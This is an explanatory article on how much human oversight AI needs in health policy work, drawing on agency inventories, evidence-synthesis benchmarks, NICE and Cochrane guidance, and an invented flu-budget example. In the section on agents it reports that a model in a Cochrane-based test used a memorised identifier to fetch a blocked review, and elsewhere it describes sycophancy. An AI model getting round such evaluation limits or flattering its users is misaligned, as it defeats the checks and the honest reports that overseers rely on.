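# Human oversight and automation in AI-assisted health policy

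## What AI does in health policy work and what human oversight means

Health policy is the set of decisions that governments, insurers and public health agencies make about which services people can get, who pays for them, and how to protect a population from disease. Much of the work behind those decisions is reading, sorting, calculating and writing. Health bodies have given more and more of this work to AI since about 2023, when general-purpose text generators became widely available. Human oversight means that people check and correct the AI's output, stop the system if necessary, and answer for the decision that follows. People disagree about how much oversight a health body needs and who should provide it.

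Executive Order 13960 requires the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to catalogue its AI applications every year. HHS listed 163 in 2023 and 271 in 2024. The 2025 inventory lists nearly 450, and HHS classes only two of them as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* gives a breakdown of the growth by agency from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

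| Agency | Growth, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | Entries in 2025 | Already deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and devices | 148% | 67 | 42 |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency | 87% | 103 | 35 |
| Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large public insurance programmes | 78% | 73 | 16 |
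| National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts research | 51% | 124 | 48 |

The last two columns are partly inferred. Fierce Healthcare gives the breakdown by stage as percentages, but the figures are almost certainly counts, because the NIH's add up to 124, the number of NIH uses in Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). The NIH had 82 a year earlier. If so, the FDA's 148% is a rise from about 27 entries to 67. Some of the growth at every agency may come from new reporting requirements, and an entry can be anything from a pilot in one office to a chatbot for a whole agency. Roughly 80% of CMS staff use AI, according to FedScoop's *Top CMS tech official says agency is shifting focus from AI usage* (2026), though the agency's chief information officer questions whether that number is evidence of any benefit to patients.

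### The stages of the work

Policy work usually starts with evidence synthesis, which means finding and selecting the studies relevant to a question, then extracting and combining their data. In a systematic review, the most formal kind, researchers search databases, screen thousands of titles and abstracts, read the remaining studies in full, extract the data and write a conclusion. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can attempt all of these steps, but the results are very uneven.

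AI models are good at screening studies for systematic reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, a test on five reviews, the two better models found at least 90% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts and cut the screening workload by 62% to 97%. At 90%, a review with only 20 eligible studies would still lose two. Models are worse at extracting data from the studies. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared the output of five models with expert records on dangerous pathogens such as Ebola and Lassa. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the output is right with how much of the right material the output contains. No model averaged above 0.67 on the contents of the extracted records. One paper may report several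 fatality rates, split by age, place and severity, and the model has to match each number to the right group.

The same unevenness appears within single papers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* reports accuracy of around 90% for simple categories and under 16% for fields that needed clinical judgement. But the scoring required an exact match, so some of that drop comes from answers in the wrong format.

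Writing the conclusion is harder still. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) took about 9,000 questions from Cochrane's systematic reviews, which many health bodies treat as the gold standard. They had AI systems research the answers on the open web, with access to the finished reviews blocked, and then split each answer into single facts. Precision was the share of those facts that the Cochrane review supported, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicted. Recall was the share of facts in the Cochrane conclusion that the AI's answer also contained. The best system had an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is uncertain, since two medical experts who labelled facts for precision agreed with each other only 69% of the time. The test also differs from real use,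 because a ministry would not block its own software from reading the best reviews. But consumer tools that could reach the reviews scored only 0.36 to 0.52, and they often left things out.

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of a treatment's benefits and costs that informs whether a health system pays for it. In *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities*, Trowman, Boysen and colleagues (2026) summarise a meeting of 94 delegates from HTA agencies, payers, industry and patient groups. The common uses of AI they list are writing search strings, screening abstracts, extracting data, running statistical comparisons across many trials and building or adapting economic models. Drug companies have begun to use the same tools to prepare their submissions, while some HTA bodies still give their staff no access to them. The delegates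 agreed that AI should not replace the deliberations of the committee that makes the recommendation.

Governments also consult the public on health rules, and a consultation can bring in thousands of free-text replies. A language model can group these by theme and count them, as the British government's Consult tool is designed to do. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes such summaries as a promising use of AI, along with generating policy options. To generate options, a language model drafts a proposal, criticises it in the role of various stakeholders, keeps the suggestions that improve its overall fit with the requirements, and repeats the process. The RAND researchers tested this on a strategy against violent crime, not on health policy, and got a more detailed draft than a plain request produced. They consider such drafts fit only to start a discussion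 among people.

Simulation estimates what a measure would do before anyone pays for it. An epidemic modeller, for example, divides a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and computes how vaccination or school closures would change how people move between them. AI can help extract the inputs from the literature or write the code. It can also forecast directly, and NCSL, the association of American state legislatures, lists outbreak prediction among the CDC's uses of AI.

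Drafting is perhaps the most ordinary use. HHS staff have tools for writing first drafts, and the CDC has piloted OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. According to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, an internal CDC study rated 94% of its prompts as producing successful, high-quality reports, mostly within 30 minutes. This result differs greatly from that of the Cochrane test, most likely because the two measured success differently. A report can satisfy the person who asked for it and still omit half of what a systematic review would contain.

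At the last stage, officials and insurers apply the policy to individuals. Software helps them decide who qualifies for a public programme or whether to grant prior authorisation, the approval a patient needs before an insurer will cover a treatment. *The unraveling of prior authorization*, from Becker's ASC, reports that contractors with AI tools have handled such requests in six states since the start of 2026, for selected services in traditional Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. An error at this stage can deprive a patient of treatment within days, whereas several more people handle an evidence summary before an error in it affects anyone.

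### How checking differs by type of system

In these inventories and laws, "AI" covers quite different kinds of software, and a check that works for one kind can be useless for another.

A rule-based program applies conditions that a person wrote down, such as that applicants below a certain income qualify. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, calls such programs transparent and relatively easy to audit. When antibody treatments for COVID-19 were scarce, some American states ranked patients by formulas that took account of race or sex, and because the logic was explicit, opponents could challenge it under anti-discrimination law. To check such a program, a reviewer compares the rules with the statute and runs test cases with known answers. Without these checks, the program can repeat a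 mistake in every case that meets the condition. According to Hoffmann, programming errors, flawed data and poor oversight led to hundreds of thousands of improper removals in 2023, when states reassessed who still qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

Predictive models use past cases to learn a formula that turns the features of a new case into a score, such as the probability that a bill is fraudulent. CMS runs about 250 models a day to flag suspicious billing among 4 to 5 million daily claims, and it has roughly 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per investigator per day, so people review only the riskiest. Nobody can tell whether a score is right by reading it, so checking a model requires comparing its scores with outcomes over many cases and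 for different groups of patients. The check must also include some cases the model did not flag, because investigators who review only flagged claims will find false alarms but not the fraud the model missed.

Generative systems produce new text each time, so every output needs its own check. A model that summarised one study correctly may misreport the next in equally confident prose. The reviewer has to go back to the sources, which takes up much of the time the tool saved.

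Agents can also search, open files and run code over many steps with little human intervention. According to FedScoop's *CDC targets agentic AI use in new AI strategy*, almost 10% of the CDC's AI uses in 2025 were agents, and the FDA opened an agent platform to all its staff that December. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that use of the platform is optional and that the FDA promises built-in human oversight. Reviewers need a record of the agent's steps as well as its result. One model studied by Jung and colleagues was cut off from the finished Cochrane reviews, and its answer alone would have looked like good research. They found that it had used a memorised identifier and another database to fetch the article it was supposed to work without.

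### The terms of oversight

Take an invented health ministry with 40 million euros to reduce hospital admissions for influenza next winter. An official asks a language model how to spend the money. It returns five policy options, ranked, with an evidence summary that cites some thirty studies:

1. evening and weekend vaccination clinics for people over 65
2. rapid tests and antiviral drugs in care homes
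3. vaccination in schools
4. vaccination of care-home staff
5. text-message reminders to patients with chronic illness

The clinics would cost 30 million euros and prevent 3,000 admissions, or 10,000 euros per admission prevented. The antivirals would cost 12,000 euros per admission prevented.

If a person must approve or amend this list before it takes effect, the ministry has a *human in the loop*. The CDC requires its experts to review all public communications that staff produce with AI before they are used. If the system instead ordered vaccine and booked clinics by itself all winter, while an official watched the figures and could step in, the ministry would have a *human on the loop*. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, argued for something close to this in October 2026. Rojas said that staff cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable",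 and that agents should do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and under continuous monitoring. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also quotes a customs official who still wants people in the loop.

People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Trowman and colleagues say the HTA field still needs a working definition of "human-in-the-loop", and they count checking only a sample of outputs as a form of minimal oversight. Checking a sample can be sensible, but no one approves the remaining outputs before they take effect.

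*Augmentation* means using AI to support an expert's judgement without replacing it. The term describes how people use the tool, whereas the loop terms describe who must act and when. An official who signs the flu list without reading it is in the loop, but the AI has not augmented their judgement. One reason this happens is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. An analyst would show this bias by keeping the model's estimate of 3,000 admissions when the ministry's own hospital records pointed to a much lower number.

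*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, be judged on it and bear the consequences. It differs from causal responsibility, which concerns whose act or what fault produced the outcome, and from legal liability, which concerns whether a court can order payment or impose a penalty. A person or body can bear one of these without the others. Suppose the model misread a study, the analyst missed the error, and the clinics prevented few admissions. The misreading and the missed check both helped to cause the failure, but the minister who chose the clinics has to explain it to parliament. Quite possibly nobody is liable, since a poor policy choice is seldom unlawful.

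### What a reviewer could check

The most mechanical check on the flu list is whether each study exists and supports the sentence that cites it. A reviewer can do this with patience and library access. To tell whether the summary omits studies with contrary findings, the reviewer also needs to search the literature or already know the field.

The calculations are also easy to check, since 30 million divided by 3,000 is 10,000. Checking the assumptions takes more expertise. The model may use 60% as the share of admissions the vaccine prevents among the people it reaches, when the true figure is 40% in a season with a poorly matched strain. The clinics would then prevent 2,000 admissions at 15,000 euros each, and the antivirals would move into first place, even though every citation and calculation was correct.

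Missing options are harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that they are missing. A nurse who has worked through several winters might ask why the list has nothing on care at home for patients who are ill but stable, but someone who starts from the five listed options may never think of adding another.

The ranking also depends on value judgements. Ordering the options by cost per admission prevented counts every admission equally and favours people who are cheap to reach. A ministry that cared more about remote districts, or about children's lost schooling, could accept every number in the summary and still choose a different option. A reviewer can point out these judgements but may not have the authority to make them.

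People who disagree about oversight mostly disagree about who should carry out these checks and how useful the checks are. One view is that experts should decide, with AI in a supporting role, because policy choices depend on context and values that a model cannot be trusted to weigh. Another is that machines should take over the tasks they measurably do better, because people can make the results worse when they correct a more accurate system. A third is that the individual reviewer is a false safeguard, and that responsibility belongs with the institutions that choose, test and run the system.

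## The case for keeping experts in charge

Most official guidance on AI in health holds that experts should decide and AI should assist them. Supporters of this view would let software read studies or build economic models, provided that someone with relevant knowledge checks the output and a person makes the decision. They give at least five reasons, usually together, but only some depend on AI making mistakes. One way to separate them is to ask whether each reason would still hold if the language model in the invented flu ministry never got a fact wrong.

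### Five arguments for expert control

Policy choices depend on value judgements that data cannot settle. The ministry's list counts every admission equally, so the clinics, at 10,000 euros per admission prevented, rank above the care-home antivirals, at 12,000. If the ministry thought that preventing a frail care-home resident's admission was worth more than 1.2 times as much as preventing an ordinary one, the antivirals would come first. If it counted years of life instead, they would probably fall further behind, because care-home residents have fewer years left. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which carries out HTA for England, wrote in August 2026 that many of the questions it faces involve social value judgements of this kind.

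An error-free model could recalculate the list for any weight, or predict the weight most voters would pick, but somebody would still have to choose one. It is not obvious that this person should be an expert, because knowing more about influenza does not give an epidemiologist a better idea than a bus driver of what a care-home admission is worth. Whoever asked the model to rank the options by cost per admission had already made much of the value judgement, so a committee that sees only the finished ranking becomes involved late.

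Experts also know local facts that the model never received. Suppose the nurses who would staff the evening clinics already work extra hospital shifts every January. If the ministry pays for all the clinics but can staff only half, the clinics prevent 1,500 admissions at 20,000 euros each, and the antivirals are the better buy. The model misses this even if it has made no mistake about its thirty studies, because it lacks the nurses' rosters. This argument for experts weakens as the ministry supplies more information, and an agent could write to the hospital managers and ask for the rosters. NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025), advice for organisations that build economic models with text-generating AI, calls for reviewers whose expertise fits the stage they check. They may need clinical knowledge, epidemiology or data science as well as health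 economics.

The most familiar argument is that AI makes plausible errors, and someone has to be able to recognise them. For example, the model's figure of 60% for the vaccine's effect would be wrong in a year when the strain was poorly matched. A virologist who knew about the strain would question the figure, but a generalist probably would not. The NICE principles also warn of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe. An official who mentions in the prompt that the minister likes the clinics may well get a list that ranks the clinics first.

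This argument weakens as models improve, and it would no longer apply if a model made no factual errors. It also assumes that experts notice the model's errors, which experiments can test. It still has force for now, because models make many errors in evidence work, and a ministry could hardly find out that its model had stopped making them unless someone competent kept checking.

Another argument is that the people affected by a policy are owed reasons from a person. If the ministry funds the clinics and drops the text-message reminders, a man with severe asthma may ask why. On this view, he should be able to question someone who will have to reconsider if the reasons turn out to be bad. A model could write him a clear and accurate explanation, but it has no authority to change the decision and nothing to lose if the explanation fails.

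Part of this argument holds even if the model is flawless. The man still needs a true account of the decision and somebody with the power to act on his objection, but who drafted the letter matters less. The argument is stronger when an insurer refuses treatment to one patient than when a ministry divides a budget and refuses nobody in particular. Public opinion gives it some support. The MHRA (2026), the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, reported after a large consultation that the public expects transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI. But the consultation was about AI in patient care, and people's expectations do not by themselves show what a health ministry owes them.

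Finally, a public decision must be made by someone with the legitimate authority to make it. The law authorizes the minister to spend the 40 million euros, and parliament can hold the minister to account for how the money is spent. A ranking has no such authority, however accurate it is. The test does not weaken this argument, but a minister could meet the requirement with very little effort, by adopting the model's top option every winter without reading the rest.

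Defenders of expert committees would answer that lawful authority is not enough, and that legitimacy also depends on how a body reaches its decision. Trowman and colleagues report that delegates at the HTA meeting agreed that AI should not replace committee deliberations. When a committee hears the evidence, debates it and publishes its reasons, people who lose out have something to contest. They lose much of that if the committee merely adopts a machine's conclusion, even if it would have reached the same conclusion itself.

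The five arguments therefore support a role for somewhat different people. The arguments about errors and missing local facts support involving experts, and both will probably weaken as models improve. The arguments about values, reasons and authority will still apply, but they support a role for a minister, an appointed committee or perhaps a panel of citizens, and a vaccine specialist would qualify only as a member of such a committee or panel.

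### What health bodies require

NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) states the principle most explicitly. It bases any use of AI on "augmentation, not replacement, of human involvement", which it explains as having a capable and informed human in the loop. The statement covers evidence submitted to NICE by organisations such as manufacturers and the external groups that assess manufacturers' evidence, so it does not govern a ministry that asks a chatbot for policy options.

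Organisations that make submissions to NICE should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and if a more explainable and common method would do the job, they should present that method first. They should discuss their plans with NICE, declare that they used AI, explain why they chose the method, and report what people contributed. They also have to validate the method, list the risks they found and say what they did about them. NICE holds them accountable for everything in the submission.

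NICE treats estimates of how well one treatment works compared with another as a higher-risk use of AI. If the maker of the flu antiviral used AI to estimate from hospital records how many admissions its drug prevents, NICE would expect the company to test how much the estimate changed under different assumptions, check it with other suitable methods, and compare it with the available clinical evidence. Even then, it could remain unclear how carefully anyone had read the AI's output, because the statement does not specify how much checking makes a human "capable and informed".

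The 2025 principles partly fill that gap for economic models, though they are only advisory. NICE recommends human oversight at critical stages, such as designing the model, interpreting the results and making the final decision, with a diagram showing which tasks people did and which the AI did. Organisations should decide in advance how to measure accuracy, error rates and the time people spend on review. A company that submits AI-assisted evidence remains responsible for it, and an HTA body that uses AI to appraise the evidence remains responsible for its decision. Neither responsibility moves to the software's maker.

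NICE intends to replace its 2024 statement with fuller guidance on best practice. The statement is still labelled "version 1.0" and dated 15 August 2024, although its text now cites work from 2025. In its delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE promises a methods framework for AI in evidence generation, synthesis and review by March 2027, and sets a goal of halving the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. That goal is compatible with augmentation if the time is saved on formatting and searching, but much harder to reconcile with it if people spend less time reading and arguing.

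Some people at NICE are already considering uses of AI that go well beyond augmentation. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) lists possible futures for HTA that include simulating a committee with several models, each representing a different perspective, and trusting a system of agents to complete a whole literature review "without human intervention". An associate director presented these ideas on a slide, and NICE has not adopted them as policy. The second idea leaves out a capable and informed human in the loop. How close the first comes to what the HTA delegates ruled out depends on whether the simulation prepares the real committee or replaces it.

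Those delegates met in January 2025 at the Global Policy Forum of Health Technology Assessment international (HTAi), a society for the field. Besides protecting committee deliberations, they wanted oversight to vary with risk. Using AI to reformat a document needs little checking, while using it in a decision about whether a health system pays for a drug might call for strict rules or a ban. They considered human involvement essential in every case, but Trowman and colleagues add that its level may change as the tools develop and people come to trust them. This qualification is significant because it makes at least some of the expert's role depend on how good the tools are, which the arguments from values and authority do not.

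The forum's conclusions are not binding and are only limited evidence of what health systems want. Half of the forum's members are companies, and the other half are health technology assessment bodies, payers and health systems. Clinicians and policymakers had less input into the discussions. The delegates also said little about AI agents, whose use has since spread through health agencies.

The organisations that set standards for systematic reviews give more practical detail. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence endorse a set of recommendations called Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). Reviewers may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They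 must keep human oversight, take final responsibility, and report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain its findings are. They generally don't need to report using AI to correct spelling.

According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, RAISE appeared as a single paper in September 2024, and a collection of three papers replaced it in summer 2025. The team has since updated the collection twice and submitted it to a journal. Thomas and Hair distinguish two kinds of check. Reviewers should validate tools for screening, data extraction and quality assessment by testing whether they perform well enough in that particular review. When AI drafts text or translates search queries, reviewers should verify the output itself. In the flu case, the ministry could test a screening tool on a few hundred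 abstracts its staff had already sorted, then let it sort the rest, but someone would still have to check the evidence summary against the studies.

Human oversight under RAISE does not always mean a human in the loop. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz discuss a review of public health measures against the effects of climate change, which a government has commissioned to inform national policy under considerable time pressure. If a screening tool performs acceptably, they allow it to make the decisions about titles and abstracts itself, as long as it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. This is closer to a human on the loop. Yet they describe AI as a companion, not a replacement. They also acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how well a tool must perform, so each team has to set the threshold that determines whether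 its members stay in the loop.

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives broader guidance in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), which sets out six principles. The first, protecting autonomy, means that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. In 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, the kind of system behind current chatbots. Neither document binds governments, and the autonomy principle is too general to settle whether the flu ministry should check all thirty studies or five. Trowman and colleagues want HTA rules to align with WHO's guidelines, but bodies like NICE will have to supply the practical details.

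### Objections and replies

One objection is that experts are biased and inconsistent too. Flemyng and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people screening abstracts alone missed 13% of the relevant studies. The two experts who labelled facts for the Cochrane test agreed only 69% of the time, and many studies have found that expert judgement performs worse than simple statistical prediction. Experts' own interests may also influence them. A panel of vaccine researchers, for example, might favour the clinics for reasons largely unrelated to the figure of 10,000 euros per admission.

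Supporters of expert control can reply that human error is a reason to add a check, which can be a machine. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone. In a review with 100 relevant studies, one person misses about 13. If a tool that misses 10% screens the same abstracts, and the team keeps every study that either of them picks, they would together miss only about one. That assumes their mistakes are unrelated. In practice, both would probably miss some of the same studies with badly written abstracts, so the real number would be higher. The team would also have more papers to read in full, but the combination should still miss fewer studies than the person alone.

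The reply works for screening because a missed study is plainly a mistake. Where values are in dispute, two ministries that rank the flu options differently may both be reasonable. But a ministry that treats two identical districts differently is being unfair, and relying on expert judgement doesn't guarantee that this won't happen. NICE recommends measuring AI against typical human error rates as well as against an ideal. This seems right, and it weakens any defence of expert review that only lists the machine's mistakes. It doesn't affect the argument from legitimate authority, since a minister's right to decide doesn't depend on being accurate.

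The other objection comes from patient advocates within health technology assessment, who accept that people should stay in charge but question which people. They point out that human-in-the-loop arrangements often prioritise oversight by experts, such as analysts and committee members. They regard the experience of living with a disease as evidence in its own right, and worry that it will be lost when software summarises the material and experts check the summary.

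Suppose the flu ministry receives 4,000 replies to its consultation, forty of them from carers who cannot leave a relative alone to attend an evening clinic. A language model files their replies under "access". The summary is accurate, so an epidemiologist who reviews it has no reason to object, but the minister never hears about the carers' problem, which might have put home vaccination on the list. Under a risk-based scheme, the ministry could easily class this summary as low-risk office work. The advocates complain that institutions usually define risk as technical error, while patients may worry more about fairness or about losing their say. They want patients to help set the risk categories before the tools are in routine use. They do not oppose the tools themselves, since software that reads thousands of free-text replies might also pick up experiences that a small team would not have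 had time to read about.

A defender of expert control could rightly answer that the carers cannot check whether the vaccine prevents 60% or 40% of admissions, which is a good reason to keep the virologist. But that reason does not apply to the weight of 1.2, because the virologist has no special knowledge there either. The argument from values, which supporters of expert control often put first, helps their critics here. The wider public also seems unwilling to leave the matter to specialists. In a survey by Nesta, a British innovation charity, 52% leaned towards requiring a public consultation before the public sector introduces AI, and 20% leaned towards experts.

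NICE has accepted part of this criticism. It plans a public dialogue in which participants will hear from specialists who disagree with each other, then deliberate and make recommendations, including on what part AI should play in NICE's own work. NICE says the results will shape its approach at an early stage. But under its delivery plan, all its staff are due to receive generative AI tools during 2026/27, so some of the choices may no longer be open to the participants.

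## The case for automating where the machine does better

Critics of routine human review argue that machines are measurably more accurate than people at some tasks, and that a health body that insists on human checks for those tasks loses time, money and sometimes accuracy. Few of these critics want to abolish human review everywhere. The research behind their argument is much older than language models.

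### Why formulas often beat experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining facts about a person, a clinician's judgement and a formula that added them up with fixed weights. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would break parole, and in all but one the formula did at least as well.

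Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper to run.

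Experts are usually good at deciding which facts matter and collecting them, but worse at combining them, because they don't weigh the same facts the same way every time. Suppose a hospital planner forecasts weekly flu admissions from three numbers, and a formula that uses the same numbers is typically off by 20. The planner weighs the numbers correctly on average, but mood and recent experience make the forecasts from identical numbers vary by about 15. Independent errors add as squares, so the planner is typically off by √(20² + 15²) = 25, a quarter more than the formula.

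Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. If it gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. The nurses' rosters are a similar reason to overrule the flu ministry's model, which never received them. But people who can overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and they can lose more accuracy on ordinary cases than they gain on the real exceptions.

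### What current systems can do

Early formulas combined a handful of scores, while current models can read a whole patient file and decide what to ask next. Most recent comparisons with experts come from diagnosis, not policy. In October 2026 Microsoft reported results on simulated cases for a system that works through complex diagnoses step by step. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. An earlier comparison of the same system with physicians on 56 cases had shown a roughly fourfold difference in accuracy, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which must have widened the gap.

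The gap is smaller on real records. Researchers in Boston gave o1, an OpenAI model, the files of 76 emergency patients, with only the information that doctors had at the time. At triage, it gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the better of two experienced physicians. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so current models would probably do better. But the model worked from text alone, and none of the researchers thinks the study supports replacing doctors, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). Physicians Practice (2026) reports a similar margin in 461 other real cases, where 77.1% of the AI's recommendations were optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'.

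For a health ministry, the closest equivalent is screening studies for a review. Some developers now let software decide when several models agree, and send the remaining studies to people. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) accept a decision only if ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all reach it. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a similar design for lung cancer trials, with five agents that discuss each trial for up to three rounds. But all five run on the same model, so they are more likely than models from three companies to make the same mistake.

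The human standard in that lung cancer test was also imperfect. Three people screened the trials independently, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They had to discuss their differences to produce an answer key.

These results do not hold for every model. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a 2026 review, tested two open models as screeners. One found 67.5% of the eligible studies and the other 80%, and the review concluded that neither could safely exclude studies by itself. A ministry that wants to stop checking its screening tool therefore needs the review-specific test that RAISE calls for.

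### Why a doctor with AI can do worse than AI alone

In February 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in the New York Times that most people in medicine might have been wrong to expect a doctor and an AI together to outperform either one alone. gutsandgrowth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), a post on a gastroenterology blog, quotes their claim that AI is "outperforming doctors, even when they use it as a tool".

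This argument rests partly on a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Half could use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, as well as their normal resources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over the physicians without AI was 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 30. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

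A larger experiment gives a better idea of the cause. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which Rajpurkar co-wrote, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though they and the AI had looked at the same image.

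This second mistake can change a radiologist's conclusion. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a certain shadow on the X-ray triples them to 3 to 4, or 43%. The AI bases its prediction on the same shadow. A radiologist who counts that prediction as new evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%, and now thinks the disease is more likely than not.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best arrangement gives most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The radiologists' diagnoses improved when they saw the patient's history, which the AI did not have. If radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who uses AI.

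Rajpurkar and Topol developed this into a proposal for radiology departments. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three options. The AI could prepare a case before the radiologist interprets it, or the radiologist could interpret it first and the AI could then write the report. A department could also divide the cases, so that the AI clears normal scans alone and people read the abnormal ones. Rajpurkar said current evidence favours neither full assistance nor complete automation, so the proposal is much more cautious than the newspaper essay's headline, "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now".

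Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a human in or on the loop will probably make its results worse. They base this partly on a meta-analysis of experiments that combined people with AI. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in some medical workflows by 2030.

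*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) acknowledges that most of its supporting evidence comes from simulations. It also discloses that one author runs Curai Health, an AI company, and another has investments in both Curai and OpenAI. The essay does cite some evidence from real patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

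Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on a measurable step does not necessarily mean better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI support tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed as often as it did without the tool. A ministry might likewise halve the errors in its evidence tables but choose the same options as before.

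### Delay and scarce reviewers

Even where review improves accuracy, it takes time, and a late health policy helps fewer people. Suppose the flu clinics would prevent 3,000 admissions evenly over a twelve-week season, or 250 a week. If review delays their opening by three weeks, they would fail to prevent 750 of those admissions.

The review could catch a serious mistake, such as using the 60% vaccine figure in a year when 40% is right. The clinics would then prevent only 2,000 admissions, while the same 30 million euros would prevent 2,500 if the ministry could spend it all on antivirals. Choosing the clinics would therefore mean 500 more admissions. If there is a one-in-five chance of this mistake and the reviewer would notice it half the time, the review prevents 50 admissions on average. Each day's delay leads to about 36 more admissions, so the review is worthwhile if it takes one day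 but not if it takes two.

That result depends heavily on timing. If the ministry reviews the list in July, it loses nothing, because nobody needs the clinics yet. The argument from delay applies to checks that hold up everything else, and officials can avoid some of those delays by starting the checks earlier, though not in an epidemic that began last week.

The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes a reflux clinic where patients could once wait up to six months for an appointment. AI triage now gives them advice immediately and refers those with warning signs to a doctor. Topol (2026) adds that human care has a high error rate of its own, and cites an estimate that diagnostic errors permanently disable or kill nearly 800,000 Americans a year. These delays and errors are a reason to compare AI with the care people actually get, though the estimate doesn't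 show how many errors AI would have prevented.

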